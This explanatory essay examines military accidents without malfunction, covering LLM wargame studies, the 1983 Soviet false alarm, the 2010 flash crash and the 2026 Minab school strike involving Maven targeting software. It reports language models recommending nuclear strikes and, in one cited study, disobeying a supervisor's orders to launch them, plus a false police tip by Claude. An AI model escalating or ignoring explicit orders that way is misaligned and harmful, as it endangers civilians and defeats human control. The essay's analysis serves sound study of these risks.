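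This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training text and repeating the experiment. It also doesn't explain why models differ. Developers presumably use much of the same public writing, yet in Jensen and colleagues' study the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. League and Dawson's players had also learned from strategic writing, but they avoided war until one of them received an objective. Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn coercive tactics from books and use them mainly when told to win.

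Touchent offers a related explanation for the Japanese results. Japanese has many words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombings, so reasoning in Japanese may bring up associations with victims that reasoning in English does not. The developers have not published their training data, so the argument relies on Wikipedia as a substitute.

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained in open-ended games, and that the prospect of certain defeat could override the restraint. On this view, the training raises the threshold for violence but doesn't rule it out. In Panda and Reddie's description of this hypothesis, human feedback makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse of what Payne argues. Only OpenAI could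 test Payne's hypothesis properly, by running the same model through the same crises before and after this training.

A model has no stake in the outcome of a nuclear war because it does not die in one. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may reason about nuclear war too abstractly to inherit the human taboo against it. When the American military tried replacing human players with computers in wargames before language models existed, play became more "rational" and nuclear use rose. Lamparth and colleagues say researchers attributed this to the machines' lack of moral values and empathy.

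Comparing models with experts in a wargame cannot isolate the effect of having something to lose, because the experts' lives are not at risk either. Panda and Reddie remark that wargames, too, seem to overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

There is also some evidence that models can hold back without a personal stake or a fear of dying. In 30 English runs of Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral terms, such as references to civilians or genocide, and in 11 of the other 17. The moral terms may not have caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

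### Would a war that began this way be an accident without malfunction?

Nobody was hurt in these experiments, so none of them was an accident. The question is how to describe the harm if a government acted on similar advice.

In Touchent's game, the prompt told the model that its leaders expected to win, and launching guaranteed a win. A model that launched did what the prompt asked, much like the planning program that recommended fishing with bombs. If a defence ministry left civilians out of such a prompt because it hadn't thought about them, the omission would cause an accident without any malfunction.

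Payne's results are similar in that the software ran correctly but surprised people, who expected models to avoid nuclear weapons or default to caution. The scoring rewarded neither. But developers also train their models to avoid harm, and if that general aim is part of the specification, a model that recommends a nuclear attack may have departed from it. The same uncertainty arose over Claude's false tip to the police.

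According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, models in some simulations disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. An explicit order is about as clear as a specification can be, so on almost any reading a system that ignores one has not worked as designed, even if nobody can find a faulty line of code.

Inconsistent advice is harder to classify, because some variation between runs is normal for a language model. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the next run might recommend the opposite. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on escalation prompts, and all of them sometimes recommended nuclear force or threats in one run and neither in another. Gemini did so least often, on 13 percent of prompts, and DeepSeek most often, on 42 percent. If the buyer had required a model never to contradict itself in this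 way, all eight would have failed. Without that requirement, the same advice would have met the specification.

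## Why does war make such surprises more likely?

Designers can remove only the surprises they have imagined or met in tests, and war makes surprises harder to imagine and to test for. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and each side tries to make the other's equipment go wrong. Crews must act quickly on partial information, sometimes against machines that act just as quickly. Afterwards, governments keep much of what happened secret, so other crews and designers cannot learn from it.

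### Few examples, and an opponent who searches for weaknesses

Developers of military AI cannot collect data from a war that has not happened, so they use data from past wars and from exercises, both of which can mislead. A company that makes driverless cars, by contrast, can record millions of miles of ordinary driving before it sells anything. Maven, trained on images of Afghanistan, was of little use over Ukraine at first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes in *Machine Failing* that the trials of Aegis before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 were unrealistic. Simulated attackers came only from a predictable area, and crews could guess that a test was about to start when other aircraft left. Missile-defence systems also need very different software settings for field tests and for real use, so success in a test may be poor evidence of how they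 will behave in combat.

An opponent makes rare weaknesses matter more. Suppose a detector misses vehicles painted in one out of every 10,000 possible camouflage patterns. If vehicles carried patterns at random, it would miss one in 10,000, and its makers might never notice. But an opponent who tries 10,000 random patterns on a captured copy has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works:

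1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

The opponent can then paint that pattern on every vehicle, and the detector will miss them all. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box fooled a detector in a similar way, without a computer. An opponent could also use the same method to find a decoy that draws fire onto a crowded street, and for the side that fired, this would be an accident.

### Incomplete information and little time

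People can correct a mistake only if they find out about it. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), Sullivan, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, argues that armed forces often do not find out, because records are rarely complete and there is pressure to report success. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. If a crew wrongly records a destroyed lorry as an enemy vehicle, and developers later train a model on that record, the model will learn the mistake as a correct answer.

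People in combat also have little time to make decisions. The crew of the Vincennes had only a few minutes to decide what the airliner was. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute, according to a British inquiry that Ding cites. This gives commanders good reason to let machines do more, but they may then lose the person most likely to notice that the machine's answer makes no sense.

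### The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983

In the early 1980s, Soviet radars could detect American missiles only after their warheads had risen above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide how to respond. A new satellite system called Oko was meant to give them about 30 minutes by detecting the infrared light from the missiles' hot exhaust at launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the clearest technical account of what went wrong.

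Sunlight also contains infrared, and clouds reflect it. To reduce this background, the designers had the satellites watch American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that light from near the ground passed through a lot of air, which absorbed much of it. Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 kilometres up and in line with the Sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but at the angle chosen to reduce sunlight, high clouds could have acted as mirrors and sent bright light straight into the sensors, with little air above them to absorb it. The system reported one launch, then four more as other clouds caught the light.

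The role of the clouds is inferred from the positions of the Sun and the satellite, but what the Soviet Union did next fits that explanation. The following year it apparently began using another satellite, in a fixed position over the Atlantic, as a backup. The missile fields were then always visible from two angles, and the Sun could not dazzle both satellites at once. Hendrickx also blames the viewing angle in *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites.

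The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. A program that looked for bright points of light could not have reasoned this way. Petrov also knew the system's weaknesses. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. If that date is right, this was its first September on duty, so crews had little experience with it near the autumn equinox.

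Nobody has identified a broken part in Oko, and its sensors registered real light, although many accounts call the false alarm a malfunction. Whether Oko met its specification depends on its requirements for handling sunlight, which are not public. Petrov believed that investigators tried to blame him because they did not want to admit that the hardware was flawed and had been rushed into service.

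Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, though he is often credited with it. Officers senior to him would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A more likely danger, described by the British research institute Chatham House, is that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command that made the chain of command ready for a launch order. Even that would have been dangerous at a time when Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion.

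### Automated systems that react to one another

Each side in a war keeps its software secret, so neither can test its own programs against the other's. Two programs may both meet their specifications and still interact in a way that neither specification describes. The best-documented example of such an interaction comes from the stock market.

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

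Staff from two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their findings at length. Traders were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. There were 75,000 contracts to sell. The program sold them at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast this made it sell.

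Such a rule is reasonable as long as high volume means that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much, first bought some of the contracts and then began passing them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures for the worst 14 seconds, in which these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. At nine percent of volume, those trades alone could have led the selling program to offer about 2,400 more contracts over the next minute, 12 times as many as the high-frequency traders had taken off the market.

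By 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change significantly as prices fell. Their programs were probably doing what they did every day, and the harm came from their combined effect. Outsiders cannot check this for each program because the firms do not publish the specifications.

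### What caused the flash crash?

The official account drew immediate objections. The Fiscal Times' *'Flash Crash' Report Fails to Answer Big Questions* reported the exchange's point that half of the big sale happened while prices were recovering, and questioned whether 75,000 contracts, out of 5.7 million that day, could have caused a crash. The sale was 1.3 percent of the day's trading, but the program aimed for 9 percent while it ran, and it sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who buy to resell never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of that size.

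Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex distributes market data, called the selling program a red herring, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* found suggestive evidence of another contributing cause. Some traders normally keep prices in different markets in line by buying in one and selling in another, and this seems to have broken down.

In 2015 the American government blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had been "spoofing", or placing large orders that he meant to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. His orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders until he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall.

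Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices, and they considered the official account consistent with the data. Sarao's later admission, which formed part of a legal settlement, is good evidence that he broke the rules but not of what caused the crash.

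Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a popular share fund began arriving late as the crash started, and the delay eventually reached 90 seconds. They could not tell whether the delay frightened traders away or only resulted from the rush of trading. If it frightened them away, something like a malfunction contributed to the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and the later research has not identified one.

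One exchange handled every E-mini trade, so it could end the fall in prices by stopping all the programs at once. Opposing armed forces have no equivalent body that can stop both sides, and a commander who pauses alone may fear that the other side will keep firing.

### Secrecy, and who pays for mistakes

Researchers studying the flash crash had a record of every E-mini trade, including the buyer's and seller's trading accounts, and still disagreed about its cause. After a military accident, people outside the armed forces usually have far less data. Sullivan points out that when a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, and when hiring software discriminates, applicants sue. In the military, classification keeps data from the outside experts who would need it, and the government can invoke state secrets in court. Secrecy is useful because an opponent could exploit a published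 flaw, but it may also hide the flaw from allies who use the same equipment.

Even the investigations that governments publish can leave out the roles of developers and procurement officials. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report on the Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who in Ding's view want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

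Sullivan argues more broadly that armed forces suffer less from their own errors than companies do. A company that adopts a bad AI tool too early can lose customers or face lawsuits. When a weapons project fails, taxpayers pay, and when a weapon strikes the wrong people, those people suffer most of the harm. Competition with other countries also gives armed forces a reason to move quickly. Sullivan cites the Pentagon's AI strategy, under which moving too slowly counts as a greater danger than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with what people want.

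One of Sullivan's examples is Israel's use of AI in Gaza, which increased the number of targets its forces identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. The accuracy of the systems is unknown, but if 1 percent of targets were mistakes both before and after, mistakes would have risen from one every two years to one every day. Lawful civilian deaths can also increase, though these are not accidents because they are foreseen. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage for each strike, not for the whole campaign.

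Another example is "Test in Ukraine", a programme that lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front. The companies get quick feedback, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk. The trials might cause accidents, but they also provide the realistic data that weapons developers usually lack, which might prevent some later accidents.

Sullivan overstates the contrast with business. The trading firms of 2010 also imposed losses on strangers, and armed forces suffer serious consequences when they kill their own people. The Air Force restricted the Patriot batteries after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, whereas nobody in the Navy was disciplined over Flight 655. Sullivan's argument is therefore strongest when the victims are foreign civilians, who have little power to make an armed force change.

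### Normal accidents

Even careful organisations have accidents, which poor incentives do not explain. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event triggers the next with little time or slack to intervene. Because small problems then spread fast, tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

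The accidents Perrow describes usually begin with small component failures that combine. In 1979 American warning computers reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. According to Ding, data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station. This fits Perrow's pattern well, but the Soviet alarm of 1983 fits less well because no part is known to have failed. His theory therefore only partly applies to accidents without malfunction. It explains why harm can spread before anyone stops it, whether or not something broke, but not why a single program with a bad specification does harm.

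### High reliability, and the case for military discipline

Some researchers, known as high-reliability theorists, reply that certain organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Much of their evidence is military, particularly the safety records of the US Navy's submarines and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They say such organisations defer to experienced people whatever their rank, study small failures before they become large ones, and move authority up or down as the situation requires. Armed forces have some advantages here, because they can make crews rehearse the same emergency many times and order every unit to adopt a lesson.

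This is the best argument that military discipline and testing reduce the risk, and it has a real record behind it. But Ding notes that in many of the operations these researchers studied, such as flying aircraft outside combat, safety was protected from competing goals. In battle, a crew that waits to be sure may die. Practice also helps most with situations that people have anticipated and rehearsed.

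Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both theories on nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Either good organisation or luck could explain why there had been no accidental nuclear war, so Sagan looked for near misses in American records. He had expected the evidence to favour high-reliability theory, but he found many close calls, some of them caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead, and an officer stopped the aircraft on the runway.

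Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He also found that organisations often learned little from such events, partly because they hid them or treated them as successes. Supporters of high-reliability theory can answer that somebody stopped the fighters, and that somebody questioned the alarm in 1983. A near miss is evidence both that a danger existed and that a safeguard worked, so counting near misses cannot fully settle the dispute.

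### Ding's argument about how armed forces buy software

Ding thinks both schools look too late, at organisations that already have the equipment. In the usual "waterfall" method of military software development, officials write the requirements, contractors build the program, and the people who will use it try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays, leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and makes even known problems hard to correct. Four cases support the argument:

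| Case | How developers treated users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An RCA engineer with combat experience pressed in vain for a display of whether aircraft were climbing or descending | Crew members had to work it out themselves during a battle |
| Patriot, 2003 | The Army and the contractor, Raytheon, left known problems in identifying aircraft uncorrected | Crews had little time or information with which to overrule the computer |
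| USS John McCain, 2017 | The Navy modernised the navigation system without consulting its own experts on human factors | Confusion over which station controlled the ship's propellers |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | An Air Force team called Kessel Run developed the planning software in short cycles with its users | The team fixed an overload within 12 hours |

The Vincennes case is the most convincing, because the missing display is the one Admiral Crowe recommended after the shootdown. The engineer, Matt Jaffe, recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting lasting a few hours. The McCain case is also a problem for high-reliability theory, which values experienced operators who can bypass procedures. The ship's commander did not understand some automatic functions, so he became used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards.

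Four cases cannot establish how much of the risk comes from procurement. Ding chose three accidents involving waterfall software and one success involving the alternative, and did not count the waterfall systems that have run for years without a disaster. The success lasted 17 days and involved scheduling flights, not choosing targets. All four cases are American. Ding also accepts that the other theories explain part of what happened. For example, the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 may have arisen because Patriot radars were close together and following the same aircraft. That is the kind of unexpected interaction Perrow described, and consulting users earlier might not have revealed it.

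Petrov's experience partly supports Ding's argument. He worked on Oko's software and served shifts using it, which is about as close as developers and users can get. This did not prevent the false alarm, but it probably helped him recognise it as false.

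## Was the targeting software working as designed when a school in Minab was struck?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and American target data still labelled it as military. According to published accounts, the causes were old intelligence, hurried checks and too much trust in software, none of which is a malfunction. But the United States has released neither its inquiry nor the software's specification, so outsiders cannot confirm that the software worked as designed.

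### What the Maven Smart System does

The argument centres on Maven, software that was of little use over Ukraine at first but has since grown from finding objects in images to helping plan whole air campaigns. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, replaced it. Shabibi (2026) describes Maven's two main parts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars. Computer-vision programs search images and video for objects such as vehicles and people. The Maven Smart System then shows their detections on a single screen, together with data from satellites, radars and written reports.

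Planners use that screen to decide what to attack. Senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets in Iran and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Planners can put a strike together by clicking, dragging and dropping, which takes minutes instead of hours or days (Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). People still make the decision, so Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

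Maven's main effect has been on the scale of American strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have struck before. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In March, the month after the Minab strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

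Maven's object recognition correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall and under 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent overall for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. Newer versions may be much better. These figures have little bearing on Minab, because the building was already in a database and didn't need to be found by object recognition.

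### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) summarises the fullest public findings, which come from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's government. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning. The first hit the ground floor, and the second hit the storey above, where children had fled.

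Teachers had heard that the war had begun and were already calling parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less to get there. A surviving teacher remembered less than a minute between the two explosions, according to Airwars (2026), so nobody had a realistic chance to notice the mistake after the first missile and stop the second.

The UN mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself. It ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. This makes a guidance malfunction very unlikely, since two missiles with unrelated faults would be unlikely to hit the same building. But the mission worked from interviews, satellite images, video and analysis of the munitions. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.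 Its evidence can show where the missiles were meant to land, but not how planners or their software chose the target.

### How many people died?

Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that Iranian state media had counted 168 dead, most of them children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* also cited state media, but gave 168 children and 14 teachers. Someone may have added the teachers to a total that already included them, which would also explain the toll of about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Human Rights Watch cited another early figure, at least 175, which Iranian authorities had given to The New York Times.

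In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. Airwars adds people from an official list to its minimum only after it finds independent sources for them. Its minimum was 152 at one stage and later reached 157 people, all identified by name. They included 123 children, all aged 13 or younger.

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, according to Associated Press | 168 | Most |
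| Iranian state media, according to The New Arab | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, according to Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | No figure |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, plus a fetus |
| UN mission, September | At least 156 | Most |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The later counts agree closely, although their compilers used different methods, so a figure of about 156 or 157 is probably right.

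### How a school kept its military label

Satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the watchtowers near it were gone and the school had three public entrances. A sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. According to Semafor, a fair amount of public information also showed a school at the site.

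The site was still labeled as military after the building's use had changed. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets, passed the site to US Central Command with a code marking it as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

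A reviewer who saw only a recent photograph might have noticed nothing wrong, since a building on the edge of a naval base looks much like part of the base. Comparing old and new photographs would have given a clue. The military has specialists who make such comparisons, but Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for one.

The planners may also have had a direct warning. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The sources believed this decision contributed directly to the strike. They are anonymous and the system is secret, but their account is specific. If it is accurate, the software had flagged the problem.

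Before the war, the Secretary of Defense had also drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to keep the armed forces from accidentally hitting civilians, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. A larger office might have asked for a new check of a building on the edge of a base, but it is not publicly known whether it would have examined this one.

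Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews of 2003, who had about a minute to decide whether an object was a missile. A building does not move, so planners can check it before a war begins. If comparing old and new images takes an analyst half an hour per site, about 63 analysts could check 1,000 sites in an eight-hour day. Checking gets harder if commanders keep adding targets during the fighting, but this strike came on the first morning.

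### Human error or too much trust in software?

Some early reports blamed Anthropic's chatbot Claude for choosing the target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part, and pointed instead to outdated data and the process that turns data into strikes. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a commentary hostile to the Trump administration, lists four causes from Bloomberg's report: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline mentions only AI.

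These accounts conflict less than their headlines do, because relying too much on a program is itself a human error. But "over-reliance" could describe two different mistakes. A planner might wrongly assume that Maven had already checked the age of its data, in which case better training or a clearer display would help. Or a planner might see a warning and dismiss it because the schedule is tight. That planner understands the product well enough, so the remedy is a rule that nobody can skip, or a commander who will accept waiting longer for the list. CNN's sources describe the second mistake. If Bloomberg's officials meant the first, the two reports do conflict, unless different people made different mistakes.

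It is also fair to ask whether AI mattered at all. A stale label could have sent a missile to this school long before Maven existed, as long as the target reached the top of somebody's list. Maven's most likely contribution was to make the list longer. Imagine that one label in 1,000 is wrong. A force that strikes 100 targets on its first day has about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one wrongly labelled site:

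1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10

If one strike in 1,000 is a mistake, a force that strikes 1,000 targets has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one. Over 13,500 strikes, the same error rate would produce 13 or 14 mistakes. The real rate is unknown, and some strikes may have hit the same site. But a tenfold increase in targets without a similar increase in checking would make an accident like this much more likely, however good the software was.

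Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison with Ukraine only partly works, because developers there complain that automatic targeting fails to recognise camouflaged vehicles, and nobody had disguised the school.

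### Applying the three questions

Nobody outside the military and its contractors can say whether the software met its specification. Maven's specification may have required it only to combine and rank whatever data the agencies supplied. In that case, presenting a wrongly labelled school as part of a naval base met the specification. If Maven was supposed to withhold any target whose data had passed a certain age, and it presented this one anyway, it malfunctioned. The alerts that CNN's sources described suggest that at least one program worked as intended, though it is unclear whether the platform that issued them was part of Maven.

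The specification probably didn't serve the designers' purpose, if protecting civilians was part of that purpose. Palantir says it was. Its spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Software that lets a planner attack a site without rechecking old data serves that aim badly. But the armed forces also wanted speed, and a compulsory check would have slowed targeting. The designers may have deliberately left the check to people, in which case the gap would be in the procedures around the software.

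On the available evidence, the operators did not intend to hit a school. The preliminary inquiry described a targeting mistake in which officers meant to hit a military building. The strike therefore fits the Pentagon's term "unintended engagement", even though the missiles went where planners had sent them.

The answers differ from one component to the next:

| Component | What it apparently did | Did it meet its specification? |
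|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk missiles | Hit the building that planners had chosen | Almost certainly |
| Defense Intelligence Agency's target data | Carried a military label for a school | Depends on how often the rules required a review |
| Target-development platform | Warned users that intelligence was old | Probably, if CNN's sources are right |
| Maven Smart System | Helped planners choose and rank targets across the campaign | Unknown |

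Minab therefore looks like an accident without malfunction, although somebody evidently foresaw the problem of outdated intelligence, because the platform contained alerts about it. The designers may not have foreseen that staff preparing 1,000 strikes would ignore the alerts, but that is a weak defence, since people routinely dismiss warnings that slow them down.

At Minab the data was wrong and people accepted it, which is almost the reverse of what happened in the Vincennes shootdown. Checking whether the building was still in military use might have saved the school.

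(The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding that the White House and the State Department rejected. That is a question about what the attackers had a duty to check, and its answer does not depend on whether any software malfunctioned.)

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle several of these points. A preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault before the formal investigation began. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to an official quoted by Egypt Independent. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and there may have been mistakes at several stages. On May 19 the head of Central Command told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end".

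The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by July 13, when lawmakers demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026). As of September 18, the administration had neither published them nor directly accepted responsibility. The published report on Flight 655 gave readers enough evidence to test many of the official conclusions. For Minab, however, the public has to rely mainly on anonymous officials. They may have careers or colleagues to protect, which could give them a reason to blame individual planners instead of the Maven programme, or the software instead of the planners.

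### A correct detection at Barisha

An older case, made public only in 2026, concerns Maven's detectors rather than its data. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was getting a lift home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press.

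Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two of Barakat's friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled the left hand. In the book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson revealed the software's role in the strike, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) connected it with the account Barakat had given the American broadcaster NPR. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

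If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A program that detects vehicles meets its specification whether the people inside are fighters or olive pickers. The commander had to work out who they were, presumably from their driving near a raid, the kind of evidence that made Flight 655 look hostile.

Better detection made this accident possible, because the commander could not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed. Barisha would count as a success in a test that measured only how many real vehicles Maven found. Detection helps civilians only if people can identify the new objects as quickly as the software finds them. Detection could have helped the American troops that night if the vehicle had been carrying armed men towards them, and a fair evaluation would have to count such cases too.

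### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Single cases cannot show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous overall. Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, tried to find out by looking at Somalia. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, which made it possible to compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, to which deaths per strike are a simple addition:

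| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes, and about 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

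The second change is statistically weak. "About 1 in 7" of 64 strikes is roughly 9, and "more than 1 in 5" of 153 is at least 31. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. The number of deaths per strike is even less stable, because one strike can kill many people.

The rise in strikes is what one would expect from software meant to find more targets faster, but the rules also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that American forces have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even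 without Maven.

To separate the causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven. They could then compare the harm done by strikes with and without it, provided both took place under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and The Intercept concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but without that information, either a modest improvement or a modest deterioration would be hard to detect.

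The technology was also immature. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected less than 30 percent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". This supports Sullivan's argument that armed forces take more chances when foreign civilians would suffer the consequences. But we can infer little from these early accounts about how the much larger Maven Smart System of 2026 performs.

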